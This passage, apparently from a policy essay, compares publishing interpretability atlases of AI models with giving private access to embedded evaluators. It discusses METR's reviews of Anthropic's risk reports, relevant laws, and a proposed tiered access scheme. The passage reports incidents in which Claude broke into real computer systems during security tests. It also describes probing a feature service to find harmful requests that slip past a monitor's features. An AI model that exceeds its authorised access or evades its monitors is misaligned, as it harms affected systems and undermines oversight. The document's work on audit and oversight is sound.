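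An auditor needs activations to check an atlas of a closed model, but a developer could supply them without handing over the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. That helps explain why companies resist granting it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Private review of Anthropic's risk reports began with a pilot in 2025, in which METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic's report and METR's review both changed as a result. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that were left out of the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

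In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

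The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the report ran to 186 pages and raised the estimated risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which is a limited form of what Casper calls outside-the-box access. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review, but did neither.

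The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report can learn this from the review, but they still can't examine the examples.

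A public atlas of Claude would not have corrected it, because the monitoring consists of software and procedures around the model. About half of the report's main claims concern such matters, including whether Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model in time. An atlas would also have provided little information about capabilities, the main reason for METR's agreement, because a list of concepts does not show how well a model can carry out a long task.

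An atlas would have been most relevant to Anthropic's claim that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One of the four arguments for that claim relies on Anthropic's own alignment assessment. With an atlas, outsiders could have searched for features related to deception and asked whether the assessment had covered them. But because feature dictionaries miss some concepts, finding no such features would have been weak evidence of safety. An atlas could therefore have given METR more questions to ask, but probably wouldn't have changed its verdict.

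Preparing for outside review can also expose a company's own mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts to share with METR later noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

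### Evaluators inside the company

Jurkovic and colleagues did their review under older terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the employee-like access on 15 October, five days before the review appeared. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It would instead show this information to evaluators, who would publish their evidence and conclusions.

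EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site. Akinai describes METR's access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, so whether METR can study Claude's activations probably depends on whether that team can.

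The first results came out in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other data.

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback of this arrangement. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence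 it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they would not know if an atlas had undisclosed deletions. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to rely on METR's because they cannot examine that evidence themselves.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier AI calls for an atlas, and none specifically requires interpretability evidence.

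The European Union's AI Act goes furthest towards opening models to regulators. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. For most models this includes the architecture and the number of parameters, so European regulators can already obtain some of what a neuron atlas would make public. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not mention interpretability, but it could become part of the state of the art. Under Article 92, the European Commission can request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which probably allows it to ask for activations.

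The code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives more detail on evaluations and outside evaluators. It does not require signatories to publish a catalogue of a model's parts.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies more on public documents. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A rule for atlases could set the same terms for withheld entries.

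SB 53 could also make a voluntary promise to publish an atlas enforceable. A developer that puts the promise in its framework and then breaks it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against making the promise.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies powers to check their claims. The approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and also lets developers choose their safety tests, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents.

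The United States has no comparable federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. One framework from June would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that under this framework CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore have little power, whatever access it had to the model.

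A draft bill from Anthropic also leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A broad federal override could prevent states from experimenting with their own atlas requirements.

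Where the law does not require disclosure, public ratings put some pressure on companies. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, most recently updated in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Its headline results concern disclosures much more basic than interpretability. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, which includes such simple facts as what kinds of input it accepts. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. OpenAI published its partial map of GPT-4 during that period, so publishing a map does not guarantee openness about anything else.

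### Amodei's proposals

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal of interpretability to a brain scan that could find a model's problems before release. He said Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most of these problems reliably by 2027. He favoured light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models. A company could comply with such rules by describing its tests, without publishing an atlas.

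Amodei's more recent proposals concentrate on access for evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed putting them inside companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. He writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", but none of the five parts is specifically about interpretability.

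Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer hire at least one qualified, independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure they have enough funding and access.

This is a coherent alternative to publication, and Anthropic has accepted real scrutiny under it. But the company also benefits, because it can keep its commercial secrets and remove evidence from a critic's report. Amodei's support is therefore better evidence that embedded evaluation is practical than that it is sufficient.

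### Public and private access compared

Private access is much deeper than what a published atlas offers. An embedded evaluator can trace a suspicious result from a transcript to the training data and then ask the engineer responsible about it, whereas readers of an atlas see one kind of evidence about one part of the system.

However, few people get private access. Suppose METR's six evaluators worked full-time on checking atlas entries, and each checked 200 a day. In a year of 250 working days they would check 300,000, or 2.5% of the roughly 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest 2024 dictionary. AI agents could read the rest, but a small team would still choose what the agents looked for. A public atlas would also attract people no company would think to invite, such as the physical scientist who built a tool for Neuronpedia's graphs.

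In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives another reason to want more readers. Auditors normally check clear claims against an agreed standard, but companies do not yet make such claims about losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra worries that talk of verification puts "the cart before the horse", and argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque expert judgement. The same is true of atlases, since a private verdict that a dictionary looked good would not help researchers settle whether to map neurons or features.

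Evaluators also depend on the company for access. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and METR evaluated Opus 5.5 without pay. Each measure removes a financial conflict of interest, but Anthropic still had the chance to edit METR's summary of the evaluation, and a company that grants access voluntarily can later withdraw it. A law could prevent that withdrawal by giving qualified evaluators a right of access. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

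Private access exposes less than a public atlas would, but it creates new targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its network that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but considered both incidents near misses. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises and use its equipment, as METR's team now does, probably have fewer sensitive files of their own to lose.

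Both routes can be slow. METR's misalignment review came out more than nine weeks after the risk report and more than three months after the 15 July cut-off for the models. An evaluator can start before a model's release, but the ten days allowed for Opus 5.5 are too short to retrain a large set of dictionaries. A developer could publish an atlas on release day, but outsiders would need time to study it.

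### A tiered scheme

The two kinds of access are compatible. The Human Connectome Project already separates open data from restricted data, and an AI atlas could use three tiers.

| Who has access | What they get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Methods, quality scores, labels, examples from public text, and a numbered stub for each withheld entry | No weights or dictionary |
| Approved researchers | A service that runs their text and returns feature strengths | Identity checks, query limits and no steering |
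| Embedded evaluators | Activations, dictionaries, withheld entries and, where needed, weights | Work only on the developer's equipment |

The middle tier would let outsiders test labels. For example, a researcher who doubts the label "requests for illegal drugs" could write 500 passages, some that fit the label and some that nearly fit, and see which ones activate the feature. The embedded evaluators could then rerun a random 50 on the real model to check that the service reported the results accurately. If the developer had falsified 10% of the results, the evaluators would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false result (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

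Someone could misuse the service by submitting many versions of a harmful request to find one that doesn't activate the features a monitor is likely to use. Query limits would slow this down, and the developer could leave those features out of the service. The evaluators would then have to test the omitted features privately and publish the error rates.

The evaluators would also check a random sample of the withheld entries and publish the results. The terms of METR's November study suggest that, at a minimum, evaluators should always be free to disclose that a company has removed something and whether the removal affected their conclusions. A stronger rule would send disputed redactions to someone other than the developer.

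Developers would have an incentive to move awkward entries out of the public tier. A standard could counter this by making publication the default and limiting the reasons for secrecy. It could also set an expiry date for each commercial redaction, after which the developer would have to publish the entry or persuade the evaluators that it was still sensitive.

Developers could start such a scheme before any law required it. Anthropic already has evaluators on site and has published a feature browser for an older model, so it would mainly need to build the middle tier and a current atlas. Other developers have less in place, but Google, Meta and OpenAI took part with Anthropic in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. All four have therefore accepted some private scrutiny, and they could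 build on the pilot to agree on common terms of access.
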